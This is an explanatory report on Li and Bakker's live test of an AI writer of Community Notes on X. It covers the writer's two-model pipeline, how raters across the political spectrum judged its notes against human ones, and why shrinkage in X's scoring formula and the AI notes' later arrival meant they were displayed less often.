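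Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a bonus of $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the measured effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about five points in another, though the second result was borderline. It had no detectable effect on participants from the survey company Qualtrics. So some experienced online workers can produce the result researchers want when paid to, but the experiments showed no sign that they do it unprompted.

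People who received no hint may still have worked out the hypothesis, and about a third of them did pick it from a list. To see whether such people inflate results, Mummolo and Peterson checked how those who guessed correctly in one experiment answered in the next. The effect was six points larger among them than among other participants, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if all of it came from a wish to please the researchers, it would add only two to three points to the average result, because correct guessers were 38% of the sample. A bias of that size could matter in a close contest between two notes, but it could not explain why three quarters of the judges in the Supernotes experiment preferred the AI's version.

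The second paper, *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson, 2024), does find demand effects. People who were led to believe they were testing a "research-based keyboard" typed better and rated the experience more highly. In another experiment, on the illusion that a virtual body is one's own, participants gave the answers the design suggested even when they had not experienced the illusion.

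The keyboard experiment is more like a study of a writing tool than a blind comparison of notes. People who try a new tool generally know what its makers hope to hear. The Supernotes experiment was blind, so a participant who wanted to favour the AI would first have had to recognise its style.

Other evidence suggests that the problem is usually small. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants believed the researchers wanted in 11 standard tasks. The resulting limits on the bias averaged 0.13 standard deviations. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports that, among 2,254 people recruited through Prolific, learning the hypothesis changed what participants thought the study was about, but not how they behaved or what they judged right. None of these experiments involved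 fact-checks, so the bias in judgments of notes remains unmeasured.

*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, discusses another possible explanation for these results, that participants may pay too little attention to the study to distort their answers. Mummolo and Peterson's data partly support this, since many people could not identify the hypothesis minutes after reading it.

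Inattentive judges who choose at random, however, move the result toward 50%, so they hide a real preference rather than create a false one. For example, if 80% of attentive judges prefer the AI's note on the airport photograph and one judge in five chooses at random, the AI's note wins 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of the time. The risk is greater if inattentive judges choose by a visible feature, such as length, because they would then all err in the same direction.

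Demand effects are therefore a weak reason to distrust the laboratory results. A better reason to run a live test is that it includes timing, rival notes and public consequences, which a recruited study usually leaves out.

### The price of realism

Ideally, researchers would randomly assign each post to a human or an AI note writer, so that the two groups of posts would be alike on average and a difference in ratings would come from the notes. Li and Bakker could not do this, because human contributors choose their own posts. They could compare human and AI notes on posts that had both, which holds the topic and difficulty constant, but such posts may differ from those with only AI notes. An outside team can randomise only what it submits, for instance by choosing at random which of two AI models drafts each note.

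Researchers can't control who sees the notes either. According to its 2024 documentation, X chooses which unrated notes to promote to contributors partly by how recent the post is and how many likes and reposts it will probably get. X also considers the note writer's record, so a writer whose earlier notes did well can get more exposure for the next one. Two identical notes on the airport photograph could therefore attract different numbers of ratings, and different kinds of raters, if their writers had different records.

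A live test also has no answer key. If the photograph was from this morning and a plausible note wrongly dated it to an earlier year, raters might approve the note, and the test would count it as a success. To detect the mistake, someone would have to investigate the facts separately, as is done for each label in a verdict benchmark.

Finally, the platform changes while researchers are studying it. According to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's decisions on content, X announced a pilot of new note scoring in November 2025. Li and Bakker collected their notes from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, and X launched Collaborative Notes five days later. They calculated the scores themselves with X's published code, so a change of formula partway through would not affect those scores. But the pilot may still have affected which notes X displayed,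 and therefore who saw and rated them.

Older results are even harder to apply to the current system. X responded to news coverage of a study of 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 by pointing out that it had since introduced requests for notes, a feature called Lightning Notes, and new ways for writers and raters to work together. The response appears in *コミュニティノートのアップデート* ("Community Notes update"), slides on the website of Japan's communications ministry.

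### Why a realistic test can still be unfair

Suppose a human contributor posts a note on the airport photograph at nine o'clock, and an AI writer, which has to wait for enough requests, posts one at eleven. Over the next two weeks, the human note collects twice as many ratings and is shown publicly, while the AI note is not. The test has real readers and a real delay, but it doesn't show that the human wrote the better note, because the AI note had less time in front of raters and the algorithm holds down scores based on few ratings.

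Whether the delay is a flaw depends on what the researchers want to know. A test meant to predict how many AI notes will reach the public under X's present rules should include the delay. But the delay distorts a test of whether AI writes better notes than people do. The number of AI notes reaching the public would change if X gave AI writers earlier access to posts, even if they wrote the same notes.

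Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers name the specific situation they studied instead of appealing to "the real world". Their example is an experiment on how often people look at each other while baking a cake together, which they would describe as a study of "cake-baking attention". By that standard, Li and Bakker studied how X's contributors rated one AI writer's labelled notes on user-flagged posts over three months. Applying the result to another platform or AI writer requires further argument.

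To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. These common raters resembled the others in political leaning and in how readily they approved notes. But many people on X rate only one note on a post, while the common raters had judged all the competing notes, as participants in a side-by-side laboratory comparison do.

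## What did the first field evaluation do, and what did it find?

Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their AI writer on X from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and on average raters liked these notes better than the human notes on the same posts. The lead was large among left-leaning and neutral raters, smaller among right-leaning raters, and probably absent among the most strongly right-leaning. X still displayed 13.1% of the AI notes to the public, compared with 18.0% of the human notes, partly because the AI notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

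Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on these posts, but only 814 of the posts had both human and AI notes. The other 783 had only AI notes. The analysis covers 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters, an average of about 2.5 each. It leaves out anyone for whom X had no rater factor, which probably excludes many newcomers. The study also appears at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*, which reports the same experiment with the same notes and ratings.

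### How the AI writer produced a note

The writer used two language models in turn. The first, xAI's Grok-4-fast, did the research, because it can search both X and the web and can follow videos posted on X. Its instructions were to find the post, look for signs that the account was a parody, and read the top comments to learn how others understood the post. It then searched left-wing, centrist and right-wing news outlets for evidence for and against the post's claims. It produced a list of links, each with a short description of the page's contents.

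The second model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, received this list along with the post and any images or video thumbnails. It had three options: write a note, decide that the post needed none, or decide that the evidence was too weak. Jokes, opinions and trivial errors did not call for a note, and the model was supposed to leave the post alone when in doubt. If it chose to write, it was instructed in a further prompt to keep the note neutral and within X's length limit, use only the listed evidence, and aim for a note that people with different viewpoints would approve.

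The photograph of the flooded airport would have been hard for this system to check because the system had no reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture. It would probably have needed a commenter who recognised the photograph or a news article that had already traced its source.

Each draft then went through automatic checks of its links, length and likely reception. To check likely reception, Li and Bakker used ClaimOpinion, the model X uses to screen new AI writers. Miller and colleagues explain that X's team trained it on the tags and verdicts given to earlier notes, to predict whether raters will find a note helpful. The AI writer therefore dropped some unpromising drafts before any rater saw them, while the human notes came straight from their authors. The comparison is fair for what raters encounter on X, but it doesn't show that GPT-5-mini's average draft is better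 than a person's, because part of the lead may come from the filter.

None of the checks compared the note with the page it cited, a step that the program behind X's first public AI note did include. GPT-5-mini also worked from Grok's description of each page rather than the page itself, so a mistake in the description could end up in the note.

### Ratings from the left, the centre and the right

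Li and Bakker divided raters into three groups by their rater factor: left (below −0.15), neutral, and right (above 0.15). For each note, they calculated the shares of each group's ratings that were Helpful and Not Helpful, then averaged these shares over all notes.

| Raters | Helpful: AI notes | Helpful: human notes | Gap in points | Not Helpful: AI notes | Not Helpful: human notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
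| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11.5 | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 12.8 | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 5.7 | 23.7% | 28.6% |

All three groups of raters preferred the AI notes to the human notes, but the gap was about half as large among right-leaning raters as among left-leaning raters. These two groups found the human notes almost equally helpful, while their approval of the AI notes differed by more than six points.

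Only a small part of the AI writer's lead comes from posts on which no human wrote a note. Those posts may have been unusually easy or uncontroversial, which would have helped the AI notes get good ratings. On the 814 posts with both AI and human notes, the gaps shrink to 9.2 points on the left, 11.4 in the centre and 4.8 on the right.

### A model of individual ratings

Averages of this kind count a note with three ratings as much as a note with 300. They would also mislead if generous raters happened to choose AI notes more often. For their main analysis, Li and Bakker therefore modelled each rating separately, coded from 0 to 1 as in X's algorithm. If x is the rater's factor, and AI is 1 for an AI note and 0 for a human one, the fitted model is:

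**rating = 0.785 − 0.015x − 0.175x² + AI × (0.104 − 0.087x − 0.190x²) + note's level + rater's level + error**

The "note's level" accounts for differences in quality between notes of the same kind, and the "rater's level" corresponds to generosity in X's algorithm. Statisticians call these levels random effects, and they call a model that combines them with ordinary coefficients a mixed-effects model. The x² terms allow for the possibility that people at both ends of the political line rate notes more harshly than people in the middle.

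The part in brackets is the AI advantage, which is how much higher a given rater would score an AI note than a human one, on average. For a rater exactly in the centre, x is 0 and the advantage is 0.104. About ten in every hundred raters changing their verdict from Not Helpful to Helpful would make the same difference. The standard error, which is how far such an estimate is typically off by chance, is 0.009.

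Away from the centre, the other two terms matter:

- At x = −0.5, clearly on the left, the advantage is 0.104 + 0.044 − 0.048 = 0.10.
- At x = 0.5, equally far to the right, it is 0.104 − 0.044 − 0.048 = 0.01.
- Near x = 0.55 it reaches zero, and further right the model predicts better ratings for human notes.

On the left, the advantage does not reach zero until about x = −1.

Even among centrist raters, many human notes score higher than AI notes. The levels of individual notes have a standard deviation of 0.196, nearly twice the AI advantage. If those levels follow a bell curve, a centrist rater would score a randomly chosen AI note above a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time, ignoring random variation in single ratings.

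Li and Bakker also fitted the model in other ways and conclude that the AI advantage "stay[s] consistent". This is true of raters in the centre and on the left. On the right, the answer depends on the version. One alternative replaces the note's level with a level for each post, which makes it closer to a comparison of notes on the same post. Another is an ordinary regression without any levels. Their published coefficients imply the following advantages:

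| | x = −0.5 | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | Advantage reaches zero on the right at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Level for each post | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.42 |

Another version of the model replaces the exact factor with the three political groups. It estimates the AI advantage at 0.098 among neutral raters, 0.095 on the left and only 0.012 on the right, although the simple averages showed a gap of 5.7 points on the right. Counting Somewhat Helpful ratings as half hardly changes that gap. The model's estimate for the right is more likely lower because it gives more weight to heavily rated notes and corrects for how generous each rater is.

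The claim that raters preferred AI notes "across the political spectrum" is therefore accurate for the averages of three broad groups, but not for every position on the scale. The main model predicts that a rater at 0.2 will prefer AI notes and one at 0.7 will prefer human notes, though both count as right-leaning. The exact point where the preference switches is unreliable, because the model fits a simple curve mostly to moderate raters, and such a curve can be wrong at the ends.

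The weak result on the right could matter more than that group's size suggests. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that the most active tenth of raters behave in a mostly Republican-leaning way, while contributors as a whole lean slightly Democratic. Andreou and Sirivianos find that people who have rated at least 50 notes form two political camps, with relatively few centrists, the group with which the AI writer did best.

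A left-right scale also misses part of the disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos tested how well a person's ratings on other subjects predict that person's ratings of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines. The first dimension of their model, which roughly follows left and right, reduced the typical prediction error by 0.049, and a second dimension reduced it by a further 0.064. The test does not show that this second dimension is the same one they identified as trust in institutions in their main analysis. Li and Bakker's model includes only one dimension, so their results do not show whether the AI notes also appealed to people at both ends of the second.

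### Does the age of a note explain the difference?

Ratings tend to become less favourable as a note gets older, and the AI notes usually appeared later than the human ones. Li and Bakker therefore added the time between a note's publication and each rating to the model. The AI advantage in the centre stayed at 0.105. In the model, human notes lose about 0.03 and AI notes about 0.02 between one hour and one day after publication, both small compared with the AI advantage.

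This doesn't remove every effect of timing. People who rate a note within an hour may differ from people who find it the next day, in ways that neither their rater factor nor their generosity captures. The analysis also measures the age of the note, but the age of the post may matter as much, and the two can differ. For example, an AI note can be only minutes old when the rumour it addresses is two days old.

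### When the same person rated both notes

A stricter comparison uses only people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, so the result can't be affected by differences between the people who rated AI notes and those who rated human notes. Li and Bakker found 1,186 such pairs of notes and 10,345 people who had rated both notes in at least one pair, which gave 21,978 comparisons.

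In 71.0% of these comparisons, the person gave both notes the same rating. The AI note got the higher rating in 54.4% of the rest, so it was favoured in about 16% of all comparisons and the human note in about 13%. With so many comparisons, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

It is not directly comparable with the much larger results of laboratory studies, such as the Supernotes experiment, in which participants chose the AI's note 75.2% of the time. Participants in that experiment had to pick one note, whereas raters on X give each note one of three grades and can mark both Helpful even if they like one much better. A tie on X therefore means only that the rater gave both notes the same grade. The Supernotes experiment also used a different AI system and posts on which its makers expected it to win.

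The high number of ties still suggests that the benefit was limited on posts that had another note, because most people who saw both notes found both acceptable or both unacceptable. An AI note is more valuable on a post that would otherwise have none, as was the case for nearly half of the posts in the study.

### Topics and media

Li and Bakker had a language model sort the posts by topic and then fitted the main model to each topic separately. These are the advantages for a rater in the centre, rounded to two decimal places, with standard errors in brackets:

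| Topic | All posts | Posts with both kinds of note |
|---|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 0.17 (0.05) | 0.12 (0.07) |
| Conspiracy theories and pseudoscience | 0.15 (0.04) | 0.16 (0.06) |
| Social and cultural issues | 0.14 (0.02) | 0.14 (0.03) |
| Economy and finance | 0.14 (0.04) | 0.11 (0.05) |
| Politics and elections | 0.11 (0.02) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Sports | 0.09 (0.04) | 0.11 (0.04) |
| Geopolitics and international conflicts | 0.07 (0.02) | 0.07 (0.03) |
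| Celebrities, entertainment and viral content | 0.07 (0.02) | 0.06 (0.03) |
| Science and technology | 0.07 (0.04) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| AI-generated content | 0.03 (0.04) | 0.02 (0.06) |

(A further category for miscellaneous posts shows an advantage of almost exactly zero.)

As a rule of thumb, an estimate is clearly different from zero if it is at least twice its standard error. By this rule, the AI writer had an advantage on most topics, including politics, where one might expect raters to be most suspicious of it. It had no clear advantage on science and technology or on AI-generated content.

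The order of the topics is much less certain. Health comes first in the full data, but its lead over politics could easily be due to chance. Among posts with both kinds of note, health falls to third and its advantage is no longer clearly different from zero. Li and Bakker call the topic results exploratory.

They suggest that the AI writer does best where there are plenty of authoritative sources. That explanation fits the results for health and conspiracy theories, but not for science and technology, a category that includes climate change and space. The AI's advantage on scientific subjects may be small because human contributors write particularly good notes on them, rather than because the AI's notes are weak.

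The poor result on AI-generated content is easier to explain. The pipeline had no tool for detecting artificial images and could not read SynthID, the hidden watermark that Google puts in images made by its models. Li and Bakker expect that adding such tools would help. If they are right, the result reflects this particular writer's lack of tools rather than a lasting weakness of language models.

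The advantage was 0.127 on posts with only text, 0.108 on posts with images and 0.086 on posts with videos. One would expect this order, since the system's drafting model receives only a thumbnail of each video, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Length, links and sources

On average, the AI notes were longer than the human notes (35.8 words compared with 26.9) and contained more links (1.51 compared with 1.23). Raters might simply like notes that look thorough. To test this, Li and Bakker added five text features to the model: length, number of links, reading difficulty, emotional tone and toxicity (how abusive the wording is).

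Controlling for these features reduced the AI advantage in the centre from 0.104 to 0.088, so they account for about 15% of it. Length made no measurable difference once the other features were in the model. Toxic wording was associated with lower ratings. Extra links were associated with higher ratings, but only for human notes, possibly because a human who adds a second link has taken particular care, while an AI writer adds links routinely.

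The controls can't rule out every effect of style. Two notes of the same length and tone can still differ in how specific they are and in whether they address the central claim or a side issue. But these qualities are part of what makes a note helpful, so if an AI writer does better on them, that should count in its favor.

The two kinds of notes also relied on different sources:

| Source | Share of AI notes citing it | Share of human notes citing it |
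|---|---|---|
| X | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Wikipedia | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| Reuters | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| BBC | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Snopes, a fact-checking site | 3.9% | 0.7% |

The ratings give little support to the idea that the AI notes did better because they cited more reputable sources. Links to the BBC, CNN, Snopes and Wikipedia were not clearly related to ratings. Notes that linked to Reuters had slightly higher ratings, as did notes that linked to Facebook or to X itself, with the link to X mattering most in human notes. In Li and Bakker's data, a link to X or Facebook often leads to the original source of the claim or picture. For the flooded airport, a link to the post where the photograph first appeared would be better evidence than a news report about this morning's weather.

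After controlling for the cited websites and the number of links, the AI advantage was still 0.094. These analyses are descriptive because writers choose sources to suit the post. For example, a post whose original photograph can be found is easier to correct to begin with. The name of a website also doesn't show whether the cited page supports the note.

About 2.6% of the human notes linked to Grok's answers on X, and other contributors may have used a chatbot without linking to it. The study therefore compares an automated account with people who had access to AI, rather than people working unaided.

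### Notes that raters considered unnecessary

Raters chose the tag "note not needed" in 36.6% of the negative feedback on Li and Bakker's AI notes, compared with 25.7% for the human notes. Raters who chose this tag were objecting to the post having a note, whether or not the note was accurate.

Most offline tests could not have revealed this problem, because they start from claims or posts that someone has already chosen for checking. On X, the AI writer had to decide which posts deserved a note, from a feed of posts that users had flagged for various reasons. Some raters thought it chose badly, and this was a prominent complaint even though its prompt included an instruction to write nothing when unsure.

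AI notes received fewer negative ratings than human notes, so the higher percentage does not mean that raters called AI notes unnecessary more often overall. If the tag was equally common in every political group's negative ratings, about 7 in every 100 ratings by left-leaning raters called the note unnecessary, for both AI and human notes. Among right-leaning raters, the figures would be about 9 for AI notes and 7 for human notes. The AI writer seems to have been better than human contributors at avoiding other faults, but about as likely to write an unnecessary note.

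The tag is also ambiguous. Some raters may use it on a joke that no one would take seriously, and others to protect a post they agree with. Raters could also reasonably find an AI note redundant if the post already had a good human note. On posts with both kinds of note, about two thirds of the human notes came first. To separate these cases, researchers would have to read the posts and decide independently which were misleading.

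### One writer and its circumstances

Li and Bakker evaluated a system they had built and spent about a month refining. They could not influence the ratings, which came from strangers, and they have published their code. But they chose which analysis to treat as the main one, and the headline result depends on that choice. The AI notes did better in the model of individual ratings, while X displayed a larger share of the human notes. Li and Bakker chose the ratings model because the AI notes had less time to collect ratings, which is a sound reason.

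Other AI writers work differently. X's own Community Writer drafts notes with Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok that X's team trained on Community Notes data. It also estimates which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and deletes its own notes if their first few ratings are poor. According to Miller and colleagues, it produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those with helpful status in June 2026. Most of the AI notes that raters on X see today come from this system, so their opinion of AI notes may differ from the opinion Li and Bakker measured.

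xAI and OpenAI are also retiring the models used in the study. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests for Grok-4-fast have gone to the newer Grok 4.3 since that date. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5-mini on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Terra as its replacement. Anyone can still run the published code, but not with the models that wrote these 1,614 notes. Repeating the study now would test different and probably more capable models. These might make fewer factual mistakes and handle video better, but it's less clear that their choices of which posts need a note would match those of X's raters.

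Finally, the results apply only to the posts the AI writer covered, which differed from those human contributors covered. AI writers had access only to English-language posts at the time, and the AI writer covered far fewer posts than humans did. In the same three months, people wrote notes on 119,526 posts that it did not cover. Li and Bakker compared the posts it covered with a sample of 1,628 English-language posts from that group. Videos made up 49.1% of the posts that only the AI writer covered, 41.4% of those with both kinds of note, and 26.4% of those that only humans covered. Conspiracy theories and AI-generated content were also several times more common among the posts the AI writer covered. The human-only sample is incomplete, because about a fifth of the posts first drawn for it were no longer online by July 2026, and some users may have deleted theirs because of a note.

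## Why did AI notes earn better ratings but appear publicly less often?

X displayed 211 of Li and Bakker's 1,614 AI notes (13.07%) and 240 of the 1,332 human notes on the same posts (18.02%), although raters on average liked the AI notes better. Li and Bakker attribute the AI notes' lower display rate to exposure, the number of raters who had the chance to see each note. The AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score.

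The evidence mostly supports this explanation. X displayed AI and human notes at similar rates when the notes had similar numbers of ratings, and also when they appeared at about the same time. Raters also rejected fewer AI notes. But the AI writer's lead is much smaller in helpfulness scores than in individual ratings, and human notes do slightly better under one method of comparing notes on the same post.

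### Why the AI notes had fewer ratings

Li and Bakker's AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. The median human note received 51 ratings, and the median AI note received 22.

Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, the median post was about ten hours old (604 minutes) when it entered the smallest feed for AI writers, which holds the posts in greatest demand. In the largest feed, the median was about three hours and a tenth of posts arrived within nine minutes, but X opens that feed only to AI writers with a strong record. The feeds may have worked differently during Li and Bakker's study.

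A note posted late may never get the ratings it missed. Laprevotte examined 152,749 notes that were at least 180 days old and needed only more ratings of the same quality to reach helpful status. After the first day, 44.3% of them received no further ratings from people who had qualified to write notes, and 68.8% received none after the third day.

A note's head start can also grow once X displays it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that the number of ratings rises by 39.3% immediately after a note is displayed. A human note that is displayed while the competing AI note is still collecting its first ratings therefore attracts even more ratings.

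Timing isn't the only cause of the difference. The median of 22 covers all the AI notes, including those on posts without a human note. On posts with both kinds of note, the AI median was 29. Li and Bakker's totals imply that notes averaged about 17 ratings on the AI-only posts and about 44 on the shared posts, counting only raters with a known rater factor. Some AI notes had few ratings because few people saw the post or cared about it.

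A writer's record also matters because, according to Miller and colleagues, X gives its "top writers" priority when it notifies contributors about notes to rate. Only 3.5% of the human writers active in June 2026 had that status.

### How fewer ratings lower a score

The effect of the rating count follows from the scoring formula. Suppose the algorithm has already estimated the overall mean, each rater's generosity and the match between each rater's viewpoint and the note's. Subtracting these from a rating leaves a remainder, e, the approval they don't explain. Let r be the average of e over the note's k ratings.

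Without a penalty, the note's helpfulness score would simply be r. With the penalty, the algorithm chooses the score s that minimises:

**Σ (e − s)² + 8.97 × s²**

The first part grows as the score moves away from the remainders, and the second grows as it moves away from zero. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives Σe = (k + 8.97) × s. Since Σe is r × k, the result is:

**score = r × k / (k + 8.97)**

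Laprevotte derives 8.97 from how X's code currently scales the calculation. It is the penalty of 0.15 multiplied by the average number of ratings per note, about 60. The penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings, each with a remainder of zero, to every note. This makes a large difference to a note with ten real ratings but very little to one with 500.

Take two notes of the same quality, both with r = 0.50, and give them the median numbers of ratings in Li and Bakker's study:

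- With 22 ratings, the score is 0.50 × 22 / 30.97 = 0.355.
- With 51 ratings, it is 0.50 × 51 / 59.97 = 0.425.

The threshold for helpful status is 0.40, so the first note fails and the second passes. A note of this quality needs 36 ratings. The formula also gives the average remainder that a note needs at any number of ratings:

| Number of ratings | Share of r that remains in the score | r needed for a score of 0.40 |
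|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 0.76 |
| 22 | 71% | 0.56 |
| 51 | 85% | 0.47 |
| 100 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 500 | 98% | 0.41 |

This pull toward zero, which statisticians call shrinkage, has a purpose. A handful of enthusiastic ratings is weak evidence, and a few friends of the author could supply them. When Laprevotte cut the penalty to 0.05 in a reconstruction of X's main scoring model, it passed thousands of notes that X had not published. Raters to whom X had shown notes at random marked 81.3% of these additions helpful, compared with 90.8% of the notes that X did publish. (The percentages leave out Somewhat Helpful ratings.)

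But shrinkage also holds back notes with good ratings. Laprevotte found 529,847 pending notes that met every other condition in the reconstructed model. Of these, 33.7% had an average remainder above 0.40, so they would have passed with more ratings of the same kind.

### Where the formula simplifies

The calculation assumes that r stays the same as ratings accumulate. But the algorithm estimates all the quantities together, so new ratings can change the note's estimated political lean as well as its score. If a new supporter shares the note's apparent viewpoint, the algorithm may attribute more of the approval to viewpoint and lower the score.

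Even with everything else fixed, an extra Helpful rating can lower a note's score. The note with 36 ratings and r = 0.50 scores 0.4003 and just passes. If a generous rater, for whom the model predicted 0.7, marks it Helpful, the remainder is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. This is less than the threshold, so the score falls to 0.398 and the note no longer passes.

X also applies conditions that the formula omits, such as the limit on a note's political lean and a minimum surplus of Helpful over Not Helpful ratings. Since 10 November 2025, nine days into Li and Bakker's study, X has run a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them. In Laprevotte's data, only 59.2% of the notes that X published met both the score threshold and the limit on political lean in the reconstructed model. Although the reconstruction is imperfect, this suggests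 that other routes to publication matter. The worked example therefore shows how exposure can determine whether a note is published, but not how many of the AI notes went unpublished for that reason.

### Notes with similar numbers of ratings

One way to correct for exposure is to set aside notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker did this at three minimums:

- With at least 10 ratings, X displayed 18.7% of the AI notes and 20.9% of the human notes.
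- With at least 30, the figures were 27.9% and 27.0%.
- With at least 50, they were 29.4% and 28.8%.

The gap shrinks by more than half at the first step and disappears at the second. Li and Bakker's counts also make it possible to sort the notes into separate bands:

| Number of ratings | Share of all AI notes | Share of all human notes | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
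| Under 10 | 30% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 to 29 | 28% | 22% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| 30 to 49 | 13% | 14% | 24.8% | 20.3% |
| 50 or more | 29% | 51% | 29.4% | 28.8% |

Within each band above ten ratings, X displayed a slightly larger share of the AI notes than of the human notes. It displayed a smaller share of the AI notes overall because so many of them were in the lowest bands, where notes are rarely or never displayed. If the AI notes had kept their display rate within each band but had been spread across the bands like the human notes, X would have displayed about 19% of them.

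That calculation assumes that the number of ratings a note receives is unrelated to its quality, which is doubtful. Miller and colleagues point out that contributors can skip notes they don't find helpful. A weak note may therefore have few ratings partly because it is weak. Displaying a note also attracts ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* reports an immediate rise of 17.3% for notes that keep their helpful status and 89.5% for notes that later lose it. Some notes therefore passed the minimum of 30 ratings because X had already displayed them.

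The minimums also exclude a larger share of the AI notes. Only 42% had at least 30 ratings, compared with 64% of the human notes. An AI note that collects 30 ratings despite a late start may be unusually good or on an unusually popular post.

The choice of posts also matters. Among AI notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed about 34% of those on posts without a human note, but only 23.9% of those on shared posts. It displayed 27.0% of the human notes with at least 30 ratings on shared posts, so a gap remains, though a difference of this size could easily be chance. If the AI notes on shared posts were split between under 30 ratings and 30 or more in the same proportions as the human notes, their display rate would rise from 13.3% to about 16%. This rough estimate suggests that the number of ratings accounts for most of the gap on shared posts, but perhaps not all of it.

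### Notes that appeared at about the same time

Raters' responses to a note can affect how many ratings it receives, but not when it was submitted. Li and Bakker therefore compared AI and human notes submitted on the same post within 60 minutes of each other. X displayed 21.6% of these AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones. The average helpfulness score was 0.28 for the AI notes and 0.25 for the human notes, a difference that was not statistically clear.

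AI notes that were on time also received nearly as many ratings as the competing human notes, with medians of 54 and 57. This is good evidence against another explanation of the original gap, that contributors avoid rating notes with an AI label.

This method discards most of the data. Only 190 of the 1,614 AI notes had a human note within an hour, and X displayed 41 of them. After allowing for differences between posts, the display rate for AI notes could be anywhere from about eight percentage points below the human rate to four points above it. That range includes the original gap, so the test can't establish that accounting for timing removes it.

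Other time limits give similar results:

| Maximum time between the notes | AI notes | Human notes | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed | Average score, AI and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 102 | 116 | 21.6% | 20.7% | 0.28 and 0.24 |
| 60 minutes | 190 | 215 | 21.6% | 22.8% | 0.28 and 0.25 |
| 90 minutes | 257 | 313 | 19.5% | 20.1% | 0.27 and 0.24 |

The difference in scores is statistically clear at 30 and 90 minutes. Each larger group contains the smaller ones, so the three comparisons don't independently confirm the difference.

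The matched posts are also probably skewed towards prominent posts with obvious errors, because an AI writer can respond within an hour of a human only if users flag the post quickly. The results are weaker evidence about slow-spreading rumours that a human contributor spots long before enough other people request a note.

### Scores from the same raters

Li and Bakker's main correction uses only ratings from common raters, the people who rated every note on a given post. If eight people rated both the AI note and the human note on the flooded airport, both scores are based on those eight people's ratings. Shrinkage then reduces both scores in the same proportion, and neither note benefits from having more generous raters.

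When scores were recalculated from these ratings alone, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. AI notes scored an estimated 0.019 higher than human notes on the same post, with an uncertainty range of about 0.006 to 0.032. This advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the score of 0.40 that a note needs to be shown publicly.

The analysis covers 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts, or about eight ratings per note. If the penalty is as strong here as on X, a note with eight ratings needs an average remainder of 0.85 to reach 0.40, which is almost impossible. Accordingly, only 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes would have qualified for display. Li and Bakker found no statistically clear difference between these rates, but with so few qualifying notes they could have detected only a very large one. The penalty also shrinks the differences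 between notes' scores. Without this shrinkage, the AI advantage would roughly double, from 0.019 to 0.04.

The posts in this analysis covered similar topics to those in the full study. But the same raters judged all the competing notes, so even this method can't remove the effect of one note on the ratings of another.

### One note against another

Li and Bakker also paired each AI note with each human note on the same post and checked which had the higher score on X. The AI note won 52.3% of 1,020 pairs. When they weighted every post equally, the AI notes' win rate fell to 46.4%.

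The two figures differ because a post with several human notes contributes several pairs. For example, one post might have four human notes that all score lower than its AI note, while two other posts each have one human note that scores higher than the AI note. The AI notes would then score higher in four of the six pairs, or 67%, but on only one of the three posts.

Li and Bakker's results show the same pattern in a milder form. The AI writer must have done better on posts with several human notes than on posts with only one. One possible reason is that a single human note is more often good, so other contributors saw no need to add another. Posts with several human notes may include more weak ones, which the AI note can easily beat.

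In a pair picked at random from all the pairs, the AI note has a 52.3% chance of beating the human note (margin of error 49.2% to 55.3%). The chance is 46.4% (42.8% to 50.1%) if we first pick a post at random and then pick one of its human notes. Both ranges include 50%, so neither result clearly favors the AI or the human notes.

Both figures use the scores that X's algorithm calculates from all available ratings, so the AI notes are still disadvantaged by arriving late. The comparison also leaves out pairs in which either note had too few ratings for a score. The 46.4% is evidence against the claim that AI notes usually beat human notes under the conditions in which they competed, but given these limits it doesn't show that the AI notes were worse written.

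### Why a clear lead in ratings becomes a small lead in scores

In Li and Bakker's model of individual ratings, the AI advantage among centrist raters was 0.104, about five times the difference in scores among common raters. Shrinkage explains some of this gap, but the bridging algorithm probably explains more. The AI writer's lead was large among raters on the left and close to zero among those on the right, and such one-sided approval may add little to a helpfulness score.

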